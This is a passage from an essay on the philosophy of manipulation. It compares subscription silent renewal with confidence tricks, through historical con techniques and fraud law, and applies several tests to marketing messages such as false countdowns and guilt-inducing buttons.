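Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that explanations like these are mistaken about what makes manipulation wrong. In her view, manipulation is not wrong in itself. When it is wrong, that is because it infringes some other right that the target has.

Gibert relies on cases in which someone makes another person reason worse and, she thinks, does nothing even slightly wrong. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), a reply to her, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters seem cheap by comparison and he pays more for one. A lawyer chooses an expert witness whose charm will win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe until he starts taking bad shots. Gibert contrasts these with a negotiator who brings up sensitive information about the other man to make him too ashamed to bargain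 well. The other man's right to privacy can explain why this is wrong.

The saleswoman is the most relevant example here because she exploits a cognitive bias for money. Many people would share Gibert's tolerance if the customer paid $5 too much for a sweater, but fewer would tolerate the salesman who used the same bias to get an extra $15,000 for a hospital scanner. Gibert could say that the larger loss infringes one of the hospital's rights, but she would have to say which one, since the hospital agreed to the price.

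Parmer thinks this is a general problem for Gibert. In another of the cases, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue and go out with her instead. Gibert agrees that this is wrong and explains it by Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert introduces this right just to explain the case. Gibert would need a theory on which people have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated. She would also have to explain why so many people are mistaken when they complain about manipulation itself.

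As for the basketball player, Parmer replies that boxers are allowed to knock each other out, but nobody concludes from this that knocking people out is normally innocent. By joining the game, players give up their complaint against being manipulated but keep others, such as complaints about privacy.

This is a strong reply about basketball. Parmer would treat selling like business negotiation, where customs of competition may excuse some playing on weakness. But a man looking for a sweater hasn't obviously joined a competition. If he hasn't, Parmer's reasoning suggests the saleswoman does him a small wrong after all.

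Gibert's view makes the case of silent renewal look simpler. The service infringes members' rights by charging them only if they did not validly agree to the renewals. In that case it is taking their money without permission, and we can object to that without appealing to psychology. The court that ruled against Amazon reasoned similarly when it asked what the company had disclosed before taking customers' billing details. Ana infringes no right either way, because the terms allow her to rejoin.

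But people commonly think manipulation makes consent invalid. Many doctors would say that a patient has not properly agreed to an operation if she agreed because her surgeon frightened her with exaggerated risks. If that is right, we may have to decide whether the service manipulated its members before we can tell whether it infringed their rights. Gibert could avoid this circularity by explaining invalid consent another way, such as by what the service failed to disclose. That would work for members who never saw the renewal terms, but not for those who read them and forgot.

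Cohen goes further in his dissent and argues that manipulation is not even typically bad. In his book, he holds that cases of manipulation share only the metaphor of operating a person like a machine, which fits some cases better than others. The metaphor fits better if the influence gets inside the target's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects she doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the setting.

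In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, his article for the 2026 debate, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, because no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of it. He also argues that it isn't bad in itself, because people could hardly live together without it, and calls it a "social lubricant". For example, a host might see that a guest is shy and ask him to help with the wine so that he has something to do and feels useful. Reasoning with him about his shyness would make it worse.

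Noggle could naturally answer that the guest makes no mistake. His fear of the other guests was exaggerated, and the host helped reduce it to a reasonable level, so on the Mistake Account she hasn't manipulated him. To this extent, the two philosophers agree that the host was kind and disagree only about whether to call her kindness manipulation. Noggle also points out in the encyclopedia that a neutral definition only postpones the moral question, because we still want to know why the wrongful cases are wrong.

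Cohen's argument succeeds against anyone who argues that silent renewal must be wrong because it is manipulation. But critics of the video service don't need that argument, because silent renewal has several features on Cohen's own list. It exploits a vulnerability, it is less than transparent, and many members don't want the result. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence prompts the complaint and whether that feature is objectionable. We can do this without agreeing on what manipulation is.

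### Good results and other excuses

Businesses that exploit biases sometimes reply that their customers end up better off. A gym that makes cancelling difficult might say that it keeps people fit. In a more sympathetic example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He probably does the right thing overall, since she keeps to her own decision, but it would be better if he found an honest way to help her.

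Philosophers explain this remaining discomfort differently. Those who value autonomy can say that Irving briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy to protect it for longer. Renzo says that Irving imposed an end on her, even though it was her own happiness, and so did not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. On either explanation, helping her counts heavily in his favour but does not remove the objection.

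The gym's conduct is harder to defend than Irving's, because he helped Tonya keep to a decision she had already made, whereas a gym member who asks to cancel has decided to leave. Nadia's documentaries do little to excuse the video service either, because its managers had no idea that she would find them. A home insurer might also renew policies without asking, because its customers want to stay covered and might forget. If most of them wanted to leave, an honest insurer would start asking first, but the video service avoids asking because so many members would leave.

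Critics can misuse the idea of benefit as well. Reviewing a book on manipulative selling by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for poorer people's decisions. She thought they saw manipulation wherever shoppers made choices that the two economists would not have made. Critics should be similarly careful about assuming that subscribers who seldom use what they pay for have been manipulated.

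Another excuse is that influence is unavoidable. When the free month ends, the membership must either continue or stop. Defenders of nudges make the same point about surgeons, who have to describe the odds somehow. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview sees a rival for the job standing by the door and deliberately bumps him off the train just as the door closes. He could have avoided that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the service had to choose some default, but it didn't have to choose one in order to profit from forgetful people.

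The philosopher Marcia Baron defends the view that we should presume manipulation is wrong, but the presumption can fail in two ways. In some settings, there is no moral reason against manipulating people at all. Nobody wrongs a theatre audience by playing on its emotions, or a defender in a game by pretending to run left. In other settings, there is a moral reason against manipulation but something else outweighs it, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

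One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether an honest method would have been better if it had worked just as well. The interrogator should have preferred an honest method, but no one thinks a footballer should announce which way he is going to run.

Gibert doubts that manipulating a criminal involves any wrong that needs to be outweighed. She points out that a negotiator who manipulates a hostage-taker into surrendering owes him no apology afterwards. Parmer replies that the police owe the hostage-taker no apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up normally needs a very good justification. The hostage-taker has lost his right to complain because of what he did.

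Forgetful members of a video service have done nothing to lose their claim against having their weakness exploited. They haven't entered a contest, and the managers have only revenue at stake. The managers could also honestly remind members about their subscriptions, and contented members could still stay subscribed without doing anything.

### The two cases compared

None of these philosophers discusses Ana or the video service, so the answers below are extrapolations from their views. Ana does better than the service on almost all of these views, but partly because most of them are meant to explain wrongs done to a person's mind. Even if she manipulates no one, she could still be taking more than her fair share, as Ruth did with her taxes.

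| What makes the act wrong | Is silent renewal wrong? | Are Ana's free months wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the target | Yes, when the member loses by it | Yes, if she would otherwise have paid |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, towards members who did not realise it would happen | No |
| Turning a person's agency against itself (Renzo) | Yes, if the offer relied on members misjudging themselves | No, unless she misleads a clerk |
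| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Yes, if withholding a reminder induces the lapse | No, because the gap was already there |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons (Klenk) | It is manipulative, but not wrong for that reason alone | Probably not even manipulative |
| Disrespect and loss of welfare (Sunstein) | Yes, most clearly as disrespect | Probably not |
| Infringing some other right (Gibert) | Only if members did not validly consent | No, because the terms allow it |
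| Nothing about manipulation as such (Cohen) | Perhaps, because of its particular features | Probably not |

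## How far the comparison with a con artist holds

Critics of the video service can call silent renewal a con without relying on a theory of manipulation, because people don't need one to know that confidence tricks are wrong. The UK Supreme Court used similar language when it called Phillip Ivey's scheme a "sting". According to Public Citizen's *Braucher on Scams, Literature, and Behavioral Economics*, the American law professor Jean Braucher saw the con men of nineteenth-century literature as a metaphor for businesses that exploit consumers' misperceptions.

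The argument behind the comparison is that confidence tricks have features that make them wrong, and businesses that exploit biases share those features, so what these businesses do is wrong for the same reason.

Whether the comparison holds depends on what makes a con wrong. If a con is wrong because it exploits a predictable weakness, then profiting from people's biases shares that feature. But it is doubtful that this feature makes a con wrong, since a poker player who bluffs a nervous opponent also exploits a predictable weakness and wrongs nobody. If a con is wrong because the con artist lies, the comparison shows that a false countdown clock is wrong, but not that silent renewal is, since silent renewal requires no lie.

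A broad definition of a con can make the argument look easier than it is. The legal scholars Barak Orbach and Lindsey Huang, quoted in This Is Common Sense's *Orbach & Huang*, describe confidence games as exploiting "judgment errors" to bring about voluntary exchanges that do not benefit both sides. By that definition, the video service cons every forgetful member who would rather have kept her $10, but the café owner who bakes with the door open also cons every customer who regrets buying a loaf. The definition leaves out lying and abuse of trust, which most people would complain about if a con man took their savings.

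### How a con works

The fullest account of the trade comes from David Maurer, an American linguist who interviewed con men about their slang. Maurer (1940), in *The Big Con*, explains that a con man takes pride in never having to steal, because the victim, known as the mark, hands over the money himself. The most elaborate cons had ten stages:

1. Find someone with money.
2. Win his confidence.
3. Take him to meet a second con man, the "insideman".
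4. Have the insideman show him a dishonest way to make a large sum.
5. Let him make a good profit.
6. Work out exactly how much he will invest.
7. Send him home to get it.
8. Take it from him in a "big store", which is a fake gambling club or broker's office.
9. Get rid of him quietly.
10. Stop the law from acting.

An earlier swindle, the fight store, had most of these stages. A con man tells the mark that he is secretary to a millionaire, who travels the country with his own prize fighter and bets heavily on him. The secretary says his employer has treated him badly and he wants to make some money before he leaves. He claims to have arranged for the millionaire's fighter to pretend to be knocked out in the tenth round. He says he can't bet against his employer, so he needs somebody with money to place the bet and share the winnings.

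The mark meets the millionaire, who waves banknotes at him and calls for bets. The mark then goes home for his money. In the sixth round, the fighter who was supposed to lose hits the other man over the heart. The man falls, blood spurts from his mouth, and a doctor pronounces him dead. Since prize fighting is illegal in most states, everyone rushes to leave town before the police arrive. The mark has lost his bet and hurries away with the rest. He doesn't know that the secretary, the millionaire, the doctor and both fighters are working together.

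To complain, the victim would have to tell the police that he had bet on a fight he believed was fixed. Con men and police officers agreed that about 90% of victims of the big cons never reported them, though nobody can have counted the unreported cases very accurately.

Maurer thought con men's methods differed from those of more legitimate businesses "more in degree than in kind". He was writing about technique, and said he had avoided passing moral judgment.

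### What scammers rely on

Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, looked for patterns in several hundred scams that Wilson had helped to re-enact for a television programme, and found seven principles. The first is distraction. People absorbed in one thing miss another. Applicants at a fake recruitment agency may fill in its forms so carefully that they never wonder whether it is real. The second is social compliance, the habit of obeying authority. Wilson, posing as a policeman, ordered a man who had just paid for a car to stay in his chair, then drove the car away. The man sat there for over 20 minutes. The third is the herd principle. People relax when others seem to be taking the same risk, so con men use accomplices who pretend to be customers.

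The next three principles are about motives. Victims who have joined in something dishonest are easy to lead on and reluctant to complain. Most people are kind and want to help. People who badly want something, whether from need or greed, are easier to manipulate once a scammer knows what it is. The seventh principle is time pressure, since people in a hurry reason less before they decide.

One pub scam uses several of these at once. A woman who seems rich befriends the barman and later phones to say she has lost a £3,500 diamond ring. The barman asks around and learns a customer has found it. She offers a £200 reward. The barman tells the customer the reward is £20, haggles, and buys the ring with £50 from the till, expecting to keep the difference. The ring cost £5 at a market stall, and the woman never comes back.

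Ordinary businesses use some of the same principles. A false countdown puts customers under time pressure, fees added at the end of a purchase rely on buyers being distracted, and a companion app that begs its user to stay takes advantage of the user's kindness. The Consumer Federation of America (2016) warned that mail scammers, in turn, use many legitimate marketing techniques, such as marking envelopes "Urgent" and addressing people by name. But a blood bank that marks its letters "Urgent" during a shortage is telling the truth.

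Silent renewal is harder to fit into the list. Distraction comes closest, but con men distract people to get them to do something, whereas the video service only needs its members to do nothing. Braucher and Orbach offer a better match. Their article, summarised in *The Origins of the Confidence Man* (2015), emphasises that scammers use time to trap people in situations where they are likely to make mistakes. A con man usually does this by hurrying the mark, but the video service does it by waiting, because a month between signing up and paying is long enough for many people to forget.

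### How con men calm their victims

In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman described how one of the con men, called the cooler, may stay behind to console a mark who is too angry to go home quietly. Goffman thought that the mark had lost more than money. He had joined the scheme believing that he was a shrewd man who could make quick money, and he now has to see himself as one more easy victim. The cooler helps him find a bearable way to think about the loss.

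Goffman listed several ways to do this and found them all over ordinary life. The cooler can let the mark shout until he is tired, keep him hoping until he gets used to the loss, or let him leave with his pride intact in exchange for his silence. Complaints departments in large shops do similar work. A manager may listen patiently because he knows that a grievance often weakens once the customer has fully expressed it. A business needs to do this more than con men do because it "cannot take it on the lam", meaning it can't run away.

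However, Goffman also counted doctors who break bad news and women who gently turn down a proposal as coolers, so having a complaints department is no evidence that a shop is running a con. What the shop does after handling the complaints matters more. Suppose 50 members of the video service complain each month about being charged after they meant to leave, and the service apologises and refunds each of them $10. An honest manager who had not foreseen the problem would start sending reminders. A manager who kept the design and treated the $500 in refunds as a cost of keeping everyone else's money would be cooling out marks much as Goffman described.

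Keeping each loss small also discourages complaints. Stajano and Wilson note that a clever gang of card thieves takes a few dollars from each of thousands of cards instead of thousands of dollars from one. If the amounts are small enough, the victims may not notice.

### Where silent renewal matches a con

| What a con man does | In the fight store | In silent renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Wins trust | The "secretary" confides in the mark about his employer | The service relies on the ordinary trust people have in an established company |
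| Steers attention | Everyone talks about the fight and the bets | The offer emphasises the free month, and nothing draws attention to its end |
| Uses the victim's own choice | The mark fetches his money and bets it himself | The member joins and gives her card details herself, and the service then treats her inaction as a choice to stay |
| Discourages complaint | The mark fears arrest and has his own dishonesty to hide | Each charge is small, and the service can point to the terms she accepted |

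The table makes the two look more alike than they are, especially in the first row. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Braucher & Orbach Article on Scamming*, the original "Confidence Man" was Samuel Thompson, a genteel-looking man who chatted briefly with strangers in the street, then asked them to show their confidence in him by lending him money or a watch. A few did. Thompson sought their trust only to abuse it, and Goffman made this part of his definition of a con. The video service may have earned its members' trust by showing good films for years.

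A company could still abuse its customers' trust. Many people accept a familiar company's terms without reading them because they assume it would tell them about anything important. If the managers hide the renewal clause because they expect this, they are profiting from trust as well as forgetfulness. This seems the best argument for calling silent renewal a con, though it does not apply to a service that states the renewal date in large letters beside the button.

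The video service also differs from a con man in that it supplies a real product. A story Maurer tells shows how much this matters. Ben Marks, a gambler in Cheyenne, Wyoming, opened the Dollar Store and filled its windows with goods priced at a dollar to lure people inside, where his accomplices drew them into a rigged card game. He never sold any of the goods. Other swindlers copied him, but the founder of one such store, in Chicago, found that he could make more money by selling cheap merchandise than by cheating at cards. His shop grew into a large department store. Presumably its windows still tempted passers-by to buy things they did not need, but those customers received goods for their money.

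The defence is weaker for a member who watches nothing, because a service she has forgotten she is paying for is worth very little to her. Still, she could have watched any film she liked, so the service has not cheated her the way Marks cheated people who came in for a bargain.

Published terms make a bigger difference. The fight store would have failed if the mark had learned how it worked, whereas the European newspaper disclosed its automatic renewals and still signed up many readers. But disclosure puts some people off, so a company that depends on inertia has a reason to put its terms where few will notice them. A scheme that would fail if customers understood it resembles a con in this respect, even if its terms are technically public.

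Another difference is that a con man can leave town, while a company that cheats people may lose their business for years. That risk is a good reason to trust a baker, whose customers decide every morning whether to come back, but a poor reason to trust a service that renews silently, because its customers keep paying without having to decide again.

### Seduction and humbug

Some offers, which customers half see through and enjoy, fall between honest selling and fraud. In *Marketing and Seduction*, Deighton and Grayson (1995) used the prosecution of a mail fraud called Chonda-Za to study how sellers draw people into a relationship in stages, giving them a more involving role each time. They called this seduction, as distinct from persuasion. The customer resists at first but then helps the seller build a shared understanding, such as the idea that a cream has special powers.

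Seduction in this sense includes both confidence games and what the two marketing scholars call play. They differ in whether the customer's gains would disappear if the shared understanding broke down. A mark who thinks he and a new friend have secretly bent the corner of the winning card gains nothing once he learns the friend works for the dealer. An older child who plays along with Father Christmas still enjoys the game even though she knows the truth.

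How closely a companion app resembles a con artist can depend on what the user believes. The same message from the app could be harmless to a user who knows that the chatbot has no feelings and enjoys pretending that it does, but close to a con for one who pays for another year because he believes the chatbot would miss him. The second user might stop paying if he understood the chatbot better.

Silent renewal barely counts as seduction, because the service does not invite members to believe in anything together. At most it benefits from ambiguity. *Product experience is seductive* (2012) quotes Deighton and Grayson's claim that "ambiguity is a necessary condition for marketing generally and seduction in particular". "First month free" could describe a gift or the beginning of a subscription, and someone who reads it as a gift may never think of the subscription. If the service states the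 price and date clearly, it removes the ambiguity and is making an ordinary sale to people who may forget about it.

In *The Humbugs of the World*, the American showman P. T. Barnum distinguishes showy selling from cheating. He uses "humbug" for glittering appearances and novel tricks that attract attention. A seller who uses it becomes a swindler only if he then fails to give customers full value for their money. Barnum's examples include Warren, a London maker of boot polish who had his advertisement written in huge letters on the pyramids. Angry travellers wrote to *The Times*, other papers reprinted their letters, and curious readers tried the polish and found it good. Another is Genin, a New York hatter who paid $225 at auction for the first ticket to a concert by the singer Jenny Lind. Newspapers across the country reported it, and people rushed to buy his hats.

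Neither man deceived his customers about what he was selling. People who bought a hat because Genin was famous may have been a little foolish, and some willingly paid an extra dollar for a glimpse of him, but they knew what the money was for. Barnum's test therefore gives sensible results for much loud advertising.

Barnum's own career is a harder test of the comparison. In 1835 he began exhibiting Joice Heth, an elderly enslaved woman, as the 161-year-old former nurse of George Washington. The Saturday Evening Post's *P.T. Barnum’s Story of Success by Excess* (2017) describes how business improved when a rumour spread that she was a machine. People who had already seen her wanted another look to decide whether they had been deceived. After she died in 1836, 1,500 people paid 50 cents each, twice the earlier price, to watch a surgeon perform an autopsy on her. The surgeon concluded that her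 supposed age was a hoax.

Visitors who came for the puzzle got what they paid for, but those who believed the advertisement did not, so by his own standard Barnum swindled some of his customers. Worse, the standard covers only customers, and not Heth, whom he put on display for money while she lived and again when she was dead. He did admit that value for money was not everything when he called it outrageously selfish of advertisers to paint slogans on beautiful scenery.

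He also thought swindling was stupid because nobody buys from a swindler twice. That may be true of hats, but it offers little protection to a member who has forgotten she is buying anything.

### Greedy and foolish victims

Con men like to say that you can't cheat an honest man, and Maurer agreed that they prosper only because their victims are dishonest. The mark in the fight store fits this description, since he was trying to rob a millionaire with the help of the millionaire's secretary. We may feel less sorry for him than for a widow who loses her savings, and he is in a weak position to complain about unfairness. But he had not agreed to be robbed in return, and the con men are partly responsible for his greed because they invented the dishonest scheme and offered it to him.

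The saying that you can't cheat an honest man is false as a general rule. Stajano and Wilson describe scams on a driver who delivers £10,000 worth of televisions to men dressed as warehouse workers, a barman who checks banknotes with a special pen that a fake policeman gave him, and job applicants who only wanted work. None of these victims did anything dishonest. Con men also have a motive for believing the saying. Goffman observed that they protect themselves from remorse by telling themselves that the mark is a fool who wanted illegal gain but lacked the decency to admit it or the ability to succeed.

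The forgetful member is not greedy in this way. The video service invited her to take a free month of films, so it is hard to say she got what she deserved for wanting one.

People more often accuse scam victims of foolishness. Toomey (2022), in *Rethinking Senior Scams?*, notes that people tend to treat scams, unlike other crimes, as a matter of personal responsibility. They also tend to assume that most victims are old. In his study, younger adults were up to three times more likely than older adults to engage with scammers. Engaging with a scammer does not always mean losing money, but the result suggests that falling for scams is not limited to a few confused people.

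A victim's foolishness hardly excuses someone who chose her for it. A swindler who writes only to people who have answered earlier swindles can't defend himself by saying they should have known better, because he was counting on them not to. Managers who keep renewing memberships without notice after measuring how many members forget are in a similar position. Carelessness matters more when nobody was counting on it. If the newspaper sends a clear reminder and a reader ignores it, she is mostly to blame for the next payment.

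### How fraud law stopped blaming victims

English judges once had less sympathy for people who were deceived. In *R v Jones* (1703), a man had obtained money by falsely claiming that someone had sent him for it. The court held that this was not a crime, and that the law did not punish a man for "making a fool of another". A statute from the reign of Henry VIII covered the use of false tokens or forged letters, but not a lie alone. The victim could sue, but that would have helped little if the liar had spent the money.

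Judges were trying to separate private lies from cheats that threatened the public. As late as 1761, in *Rex v Wheatly*, Lord Mansfield explained that the old offence of cheating had to affect the public, as when a trader uses false weights "in the general course of his dealing". This distinction doesn't help a company that exploits biases, because a checkout page that misleads a million shoppers is much more like the trader's false weights than like one man's lie to his neighbour.

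By then, the *Obtaining Money by False Pretences, etc. Act 1757* had made it a crime to knowingly obtain money or goods by a false pretence with intent to cheat. Judges were slow to give up the idea that victims should take precautions, but a legal treatise of 1806 explained that the law was meant "to protect the weaker part of mankind, because all were not equally prudent". American law was slower to protect buyers. In Barnum's day its leading principle was still *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", especially when the sums were small, according to NYU ITP's *The Prince of Humbug and the King of Debt*.

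The law also came to recognise that people can cheat without telling a lie. In an 1805 case, John Story went to collect his own post, and a clerk gave him a money order meant for a John Storey. He took it without correcting the mistake, and his silence counted as a false pretence. In *Rex v Orbell*, from the same year as Jones's case, prosecutors accused a group of conspiring to cheat a man by getting him to bet on a foot race and arranging for the runner to lose. Nobody had told him anything false. American con men were running much the same swindle two centuries later. By 1931 the High Court of Australia had held that a conspiracy to cheat could involve any fraudulent "trick or device" that led someone to pay more than a thing was worth.

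Such broad wording is meant to cover new kinds of fraud. *Humbug* (Blumenthal, 2016) draws on a remark by the eighteenth-century judge Lord Hardwicke that fraud is infinite and courts can't foresee every scheme. If Parliament listed every forbidden trick, swindlers would look for gaps in the list, as tax avoiders do with tax law. The disadvantage of broad wording is that an honest trader may not know in advance what is forbidden.

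This history undermines the defence that customers should have been more careful, but it gives less support to the claim that silent renewal is a kind of fraud. Story knew that the clerk was making a mistake and that the money belonged to someone else. The video service knows that some members have forgotten, but it can say that all of them agreed to pay unless they cancelled. The strength of that answer depends on how clearly the service told them the terms.

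### Which businesses resemble con artists

The comparison is a fair criticism of businesses that win customers' trust with a falsehood and then profit from it. A hotel site with a false countdown does this, and so does a shop that invents other buyers. The con man Buck Boatwright did much the same. He put the money for the bets into a safe with a second door at the back. An assistant took the cash out and gave it to an accomplice, who bet it in front of the mark as if it were new. It makes little moral difference that the shop's customers receive a real jacket if they bought it because of a lie.

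A free trial belongs in the same group if the company hides the renewal terms and expects people to trust the word "free". The company may print nothing false, but like Story at the post office, it keeps quiet because it knows the other person has misunderstood.

Fees that a site reveals late in a purchase are a weaker match. The first price misleads buyers, but the site corrects it before they pay, which a con artist would not do. Slot machines that play winning sounds when the payout is smaller than the bet resemble the stage of a con when the con artist lets the mark win, except that the mark makes a real profit.

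The comparison doesn't apply to a surgeon who truthfully says that 90% of patients survive, a shop that really has one jacket left, or a hatter who makes himself famous at an auction. It also doesn't apply to a subscription with a prominent renewal date and an easy way to cancel, even if some subscribers forget. If these practices are wrong, it must be for another reason.

There may well be a moral difference between profiting from people's cognitive biases and profiting from a system's rules. A piano teacher who keeps collecting a standing order after her pupil has left hasn't lied or tricked anyone. Nobody would call her a con artist, but she should give the money back.

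## The line between persuasion, aggressive marketing and manipulation

Neither a hatter who buys fame at an auction nor a shop that truthfully says it has one jacket left is a con artist, but someone might still call either of them manipulative. Sellers need to know whether an advertisement is manipulative before they publish it, even though philosophers haven't agreed on a definition. Several writers have suggested practical tests, which are easiest to compare when applied to the same product.

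Suppose the video service starts selling a year's membership for $90. Twelve separate months cost $120. Marta is looking at the offer, and the service could show her any of six messages:

1. A price comparison: "A year costs $90. Twelve separate months cost $120."
2. An exaggeration: "The best night in on Earth."
3. A celebrity endorsement, in which a film star whom the service pays says that she watches it every weekend, which is true.
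4. A true deadline: "This price ends on Sunday at midnight." On Monday the price really does go up to $120.
5. A false countdown, in which a clock shows ten minutes left but restarts whenever someone reloads the page.
6. A guilt-inducing refusal button. To close the offer, Marta has to press "No, I don't mind letting film-makers down."

### Practical tests

**Does the message inform?** Marta learns something relevant to her choice from the price comparison and the true deadline. She learns nothing from the exaggeration or the refusal button, and the false countdown misinforms her. From the film star she learns only that one person, who was paid to say so, likes the service. In the 1970s the economist Philip Nelson argued that even empty advertisements carry some information, because a company would waste its money promoting a product that nobody would buy twice. His argument applies less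 well to a service whose customers stay because they forget to cancel than to soap, which customers must decide to buy again.

A true message can still mislead by what it leaves out. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein imagines a property company that gets tenants to focus on the monthly price and overlook the high cost of electricity, water and repairs. The price comparison has a similar weakness. If Marta is likely to lose interest after three months, paying monthly would cost her $30, and the "cheaper" yearly plan would cost her $60 more. The test is also too strict to mark the whole boundary, since a funny poster gives no information, yet few people think it wrongs anyone.

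**Is the method hidden?** Of the six messages, only the false countdown clearly depends on concealment, because Marta doesn't know that the clock restarts. She can hardly miss the guilt-inducing button, so by this test it isn't manipulative, and neither are nagging and guilt trips. Radim Belohrad, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggests that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That would cover a friend who sulks and denies that he is sulking, but not the button, because Marta knows that the company wants her money.

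**Would it still work if disclosed?** In 2005 Alan Strudler wrote that a chain of events manipulates someone if it changes their behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". One way to apply this is to imagine a footnote under each marketing message explaining why it is there. A countdown timer would be useless with the footnote "This clock restarts when you reload the page". A paid endorsement with the footnote "We pay her because her fans copy her" would probably not put off many fans, because they already knew that.

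Strudler did not claim to cover every case, so a message that still works after disclosure may be manipulative. Fees shown late still affected StubHub customers who had paid them before. Someone who learned that a copywriter had worded the button to make her feel bad might laugh and press it, or she might still feel bad. We would need an experiment to learn how common each reaction is.

**Would the buyer endorse the choice later?** This test works better if it asks whether the buyer accepts the way the message led her to buy, rather than whether she is glad she bought. Suppose Marta buys because of the false clock and spends a happy year watching films. She is glad she bought the membership, but she may still be angry when she finds out about the clock. Or suppose she buys after reading the price comparison, starts a new job the next week and never watches anything. She regrets the purchase,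 though nobody manipulated her. Even when asked about the method, she may judge the seller too favorably, because people like to think well of what they have already paid for.

In *Influence* (1984), a book about how salespeople and fundraisers get people to say yes, the psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes between true and fake cues. People rely on cues such as popularity, expertise and scarcity because they are usually reliable. Cialdini accepts an advertiser truthfully reporting that a toothpaste is the best-selling brand, but he objects to people who fake the evidence, such as a nightclub owner who keeps a queue outside when there is plenty of room inside, and he recommends boycotting them. He argues that fake cues harm more than the individual customer, because everybody needs mental shortcuts to get through the day and fake cues make those shortcuts less reliable.

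Cialdini's test separates the true deadline from the false countdown, although both hurry Marta in much the same way. Even if the service set the deadline only to increase sales, the price will go up on Monday, so she is right to take it into account. The refusal button is harder to classify. Guilt is normally a sign that one has wronged somebody, and Marta wrongs nobody by declining to buy a year of films, so the cue seems counterfeit even though the button contains no false claim about the product. The same words would be closer to the truth if they came from a village film club that really would close without new members.

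*A Framework for Assessing Immorally Manipulative Marketing Tactics* (Sher, 2011) offers criteria that marketers can apply to their own work. Sher considers a tactic manipulative if the marketer intends it to motivate people by undermining what she believes is their normal way of making decisions. She might do this by deceiving them or by playing on a vulnerability she believes they have. Such a tactic is wrong, in his view, unless other moral considerations are strong enough to redeem it. A hospital that exaggerates a little to frighten smokers into quitting might have such an excuse, but a video service would have trouble justifying a manipulative tactic this way.

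By Sher's criteria, two marketers could publish the same message and only one of them would be manipulating people. One might end the $90 price on Sunday because her promotion budget runs out then, while the other does it because her tests show that people in a hurry don't stop to work out whether they will watch for a whole year. A marketer can use these criteria to examine her own motives, but Marta can't see either marketer's intentions. A regulator usually can't either, unless somebody wrote them down, as staff did at Amazon.

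### Where the tests disagree

In the table, "fails" means that the answer counts against the message.

| Message | Informs | Open method | Survives disclosure | Method endorsed later | True cue | Sher's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Passes, unless aimed at people likely to leave early |
| Exaggeration | Fails | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Offers no real evidence to fake | Passes, unless meant to be believed |
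| Celebrity endorsement | Mostly fails | Passes | Probably passes | Depends on the buyer | Passes | Depends on the marketer |
| True deadline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Depends on the marketer |
| False countdown | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Guilt-inducing button | Fails | Passes | Unclear | Probably fails | Arguably fails | Fails |

Everyone can agree about the false countdown. The tests differ most on the refusal button, because a test for something hidden catches trickery, and the button works by pressure. The button also shows that something can be both aggressive marketing and manipulation. Marta recognises it as selling, but it still uses a feeling that has nothing to do with whether she would enjoy the films. A company can't answer the charge of manipulation just by saying that this is how people sell things.

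The exaggeration and the film star do badly only on information. If that alone made them manipulative, nearly every poster in the street would be manipulative too. I think the button differs from them because it makes refusing harder. Marta can easily ignore a film star, but to turn down this offer she has to say something unpleasant about herself. That burden is very small, so the wrong is small too.

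### How much power advertising has

Some critics would judge the film star more harshly. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared the consumer to a man beset by demons that gave him a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". He argued that satisfying people's wants is no great achievement if businesses created those wants themselves.

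Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that very few wants are innate. Nobody would want to read novels if novelists had not written any, and we don't think less of literature for that. Hayek seems right that a desire can come from other people and still be worth having, so a critic of advertising has to object to the way it produces desires.

Robert Arrington thought this objection seldom succeeds either. In 1982 he argued that advertisers mostly appeal to desires people already have, such as the desire to look young, and that a desire is a person's own if she accepts it on reflection. On this view, Marta's wish to watch what the film star watches is hers unless she would reject it on reflection.

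The philosophers Tom Beauchamp (1984) and Roger Crisp (1987) both argued that advertising which doesn't inform can be manipulative. In reply to Arrington, Crisp argued that persuasive advertising works on people without their knowledge and produces desires without giving them a chance to decide. If Marta's wish arose that way, her approval of it proves little, because she doesn't know what she is approving. But Crisp's description fits secret influence better than a film star on a poster. According to the encyclopedia, the popular picture of subliminal advertising is almost certainly a wild exaggeration, so it is a weak example for critics to rely on.

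In 1997, Michael Phillips drew on a large body of research to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power. Companies still pay for advertising partly because it can be worth its cost if it moves a few customers from one brand to another, even if it creates no new desires.

If Phillips is right, advertising does less harm than Galbraith feared, though it can still be an attempt to manipulate people even when it has little effect. His conclusion also shouldn't reassure anyone about checkout pages, because a website has more control over people's choices than a poster they walk past. It sets the order in which prices appear, the default option and the words on the buttons. StubHub, for example, raised spending among people who were already looking for tickets by showing its fees late in the purchase.

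### Nudges and the framing defence

Some people arrange choices for others without selling anything. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to get people to make better choices. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging her customers.

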